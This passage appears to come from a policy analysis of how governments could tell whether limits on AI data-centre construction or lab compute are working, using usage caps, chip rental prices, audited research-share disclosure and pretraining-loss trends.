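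Usage caps show how much AI service reaches customers. An official could record how much work each subscription allows at peak hours and repeat Futurum's survey question about whether usage limits had slowed people's work. If a cap tightens two months after a permit pause begins, the pause is almost certainly not the cause, because the data centres it blocked would not have opened by then.

Chip rental prices show whether labs are outbidding start-ups and universities. The official should track the price of one chip, for one contract length, from one source, and use transaction prices where possible. A jump in demand also raises rental prices, so a rise is evidence against the limit only if the delayed data-centre capacity would have been running by then.

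To tell whether a limit is reducing a lab's research or its other work, a government needs to know both the lab's total compute and the share used for research. The share alone isn't enough, because it can rise even if the lab does no more research than it had planned. Labs don't regularly publish the research share, so a government should require audited disclosure of it before or when it imposes a limit.

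To see whether the frontier has slowed, officials can track pretraining loss and the capability of finished models, but comparing progress before and after a limit can mislead them. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. A government that had introduced a limit in February 2026 would have seen progress speed up straight afterwards, even if the limit was working. Lorica would also watch how much of the work of developing models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.
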